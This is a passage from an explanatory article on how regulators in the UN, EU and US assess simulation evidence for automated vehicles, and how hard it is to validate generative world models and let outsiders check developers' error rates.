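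Much of the detail is still under discussion. In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision. GlobalAutoRegs also lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues in separate talks on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle rules.

The European Union already has approval rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026. As adopted, they cover driverless vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs, or in automated parking. They include criteria for assessing virtual test results and define unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. Manufacturers must also consider some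 exceptionally unlikely situations, for which simulation is often the only practical test.

In the United States, federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary. NHTSA began updating it on 31 July 2026 and will accept comments for a year. The update may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and advanced testing methods. For now, no federal rule requires a company to prove before deployment that its simulator is accurate. NHTSA's main power is to act on defects after deployment, as with the two recalls.

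### How a generative model measures up

These requirements do not exclude generative models, but several are harder to meet with one than with a conventional simulator. The developers of a physics engine can list what they left out, such as how metal crumples. A generative model's limits depend on what it learned from its training data, and its developers discover many of them only by testing. DeepMind's list of limitations for Genie 3 is a useful start, but it does not give the speeds, distances or types of encounter at which predictions become unreliable.

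Error is also harder to estimate for a diffusion model than for a physics engine, where an engineer can halve the time step and see how much the result changes. Adding denoising steps to a diffusion model brings the result closer to what the model learned, which may itself be wrong. Only a comparison with real outcomes can reveal that error. For crashes, there are few real examples to compare against, as described earlier, and the company has to repeat the comparison whenever it retrains the model.

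With the same software, hardware, starting scene and random seed, a developer can usually get the same video again from a generative model. Comparing two versions of a driving policy is harder. In a scripted simulator, a van can pull out at the same moment for both versions. In a generative model, the first difference in steering can change everything that follows, even with the same seed, so engineers have to compare many runs. If the old version crashes in 20% of runs and the new one in 10%, they need about 200 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

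A manufacturer could make the task manageable by using the generative model only for rain, glare and darkness, and leaving all motion to conventional software. The generated video would then need to support a claim that the car can see a cyclist at night, which engineers can check against real footage, but not a claim about how often cyclists swerve. The UN approach suits such a limited claim because it ties the required quality of the simulation to its purpose.

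### Whether outsiders can check the evidence

Developers argue that a safety case doesn't have to rest on a single test. Waymo calls simulation one of three pillars of its approach, and Baidu still drives hundreds of thousands of kilometres before each release. If a simulator wrongly shows a safe outcome, a track test or supervised drive may still expose the fault. The argument is sound for common hazards and for those a test track can reproduce, such as a closed ramp. It is weaker for very rare events, because road tests probably won't include them and the simulator may be the only source of evidence.

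Critics object that nobody outside the company can tell how good that evidence is. The public record supports them, since none of the four developers has published a collision recall or a false collision rate. London adds that even experts find it extremely hard to compare simulators, because accuracy depends on how engineers configure them, and that an industry group is still working on common measures. The UN rules will partly answer the objection by giving approval authorities access to a manufacturer's documentation, but independent researchers will not necessarily get the same access. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

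Companies have commercial reasons to keep their models and driving logs private, but they could publish error rates without releasing either. An independent laboratory could test each company's model on a secret collection of recorded crashes and near misses and publish how often the model simulated the correct ending. Differences in sensors between cars would complicate this, but Waymo's model can convert ordinary dashcam video into the form Waymo's own system uses.
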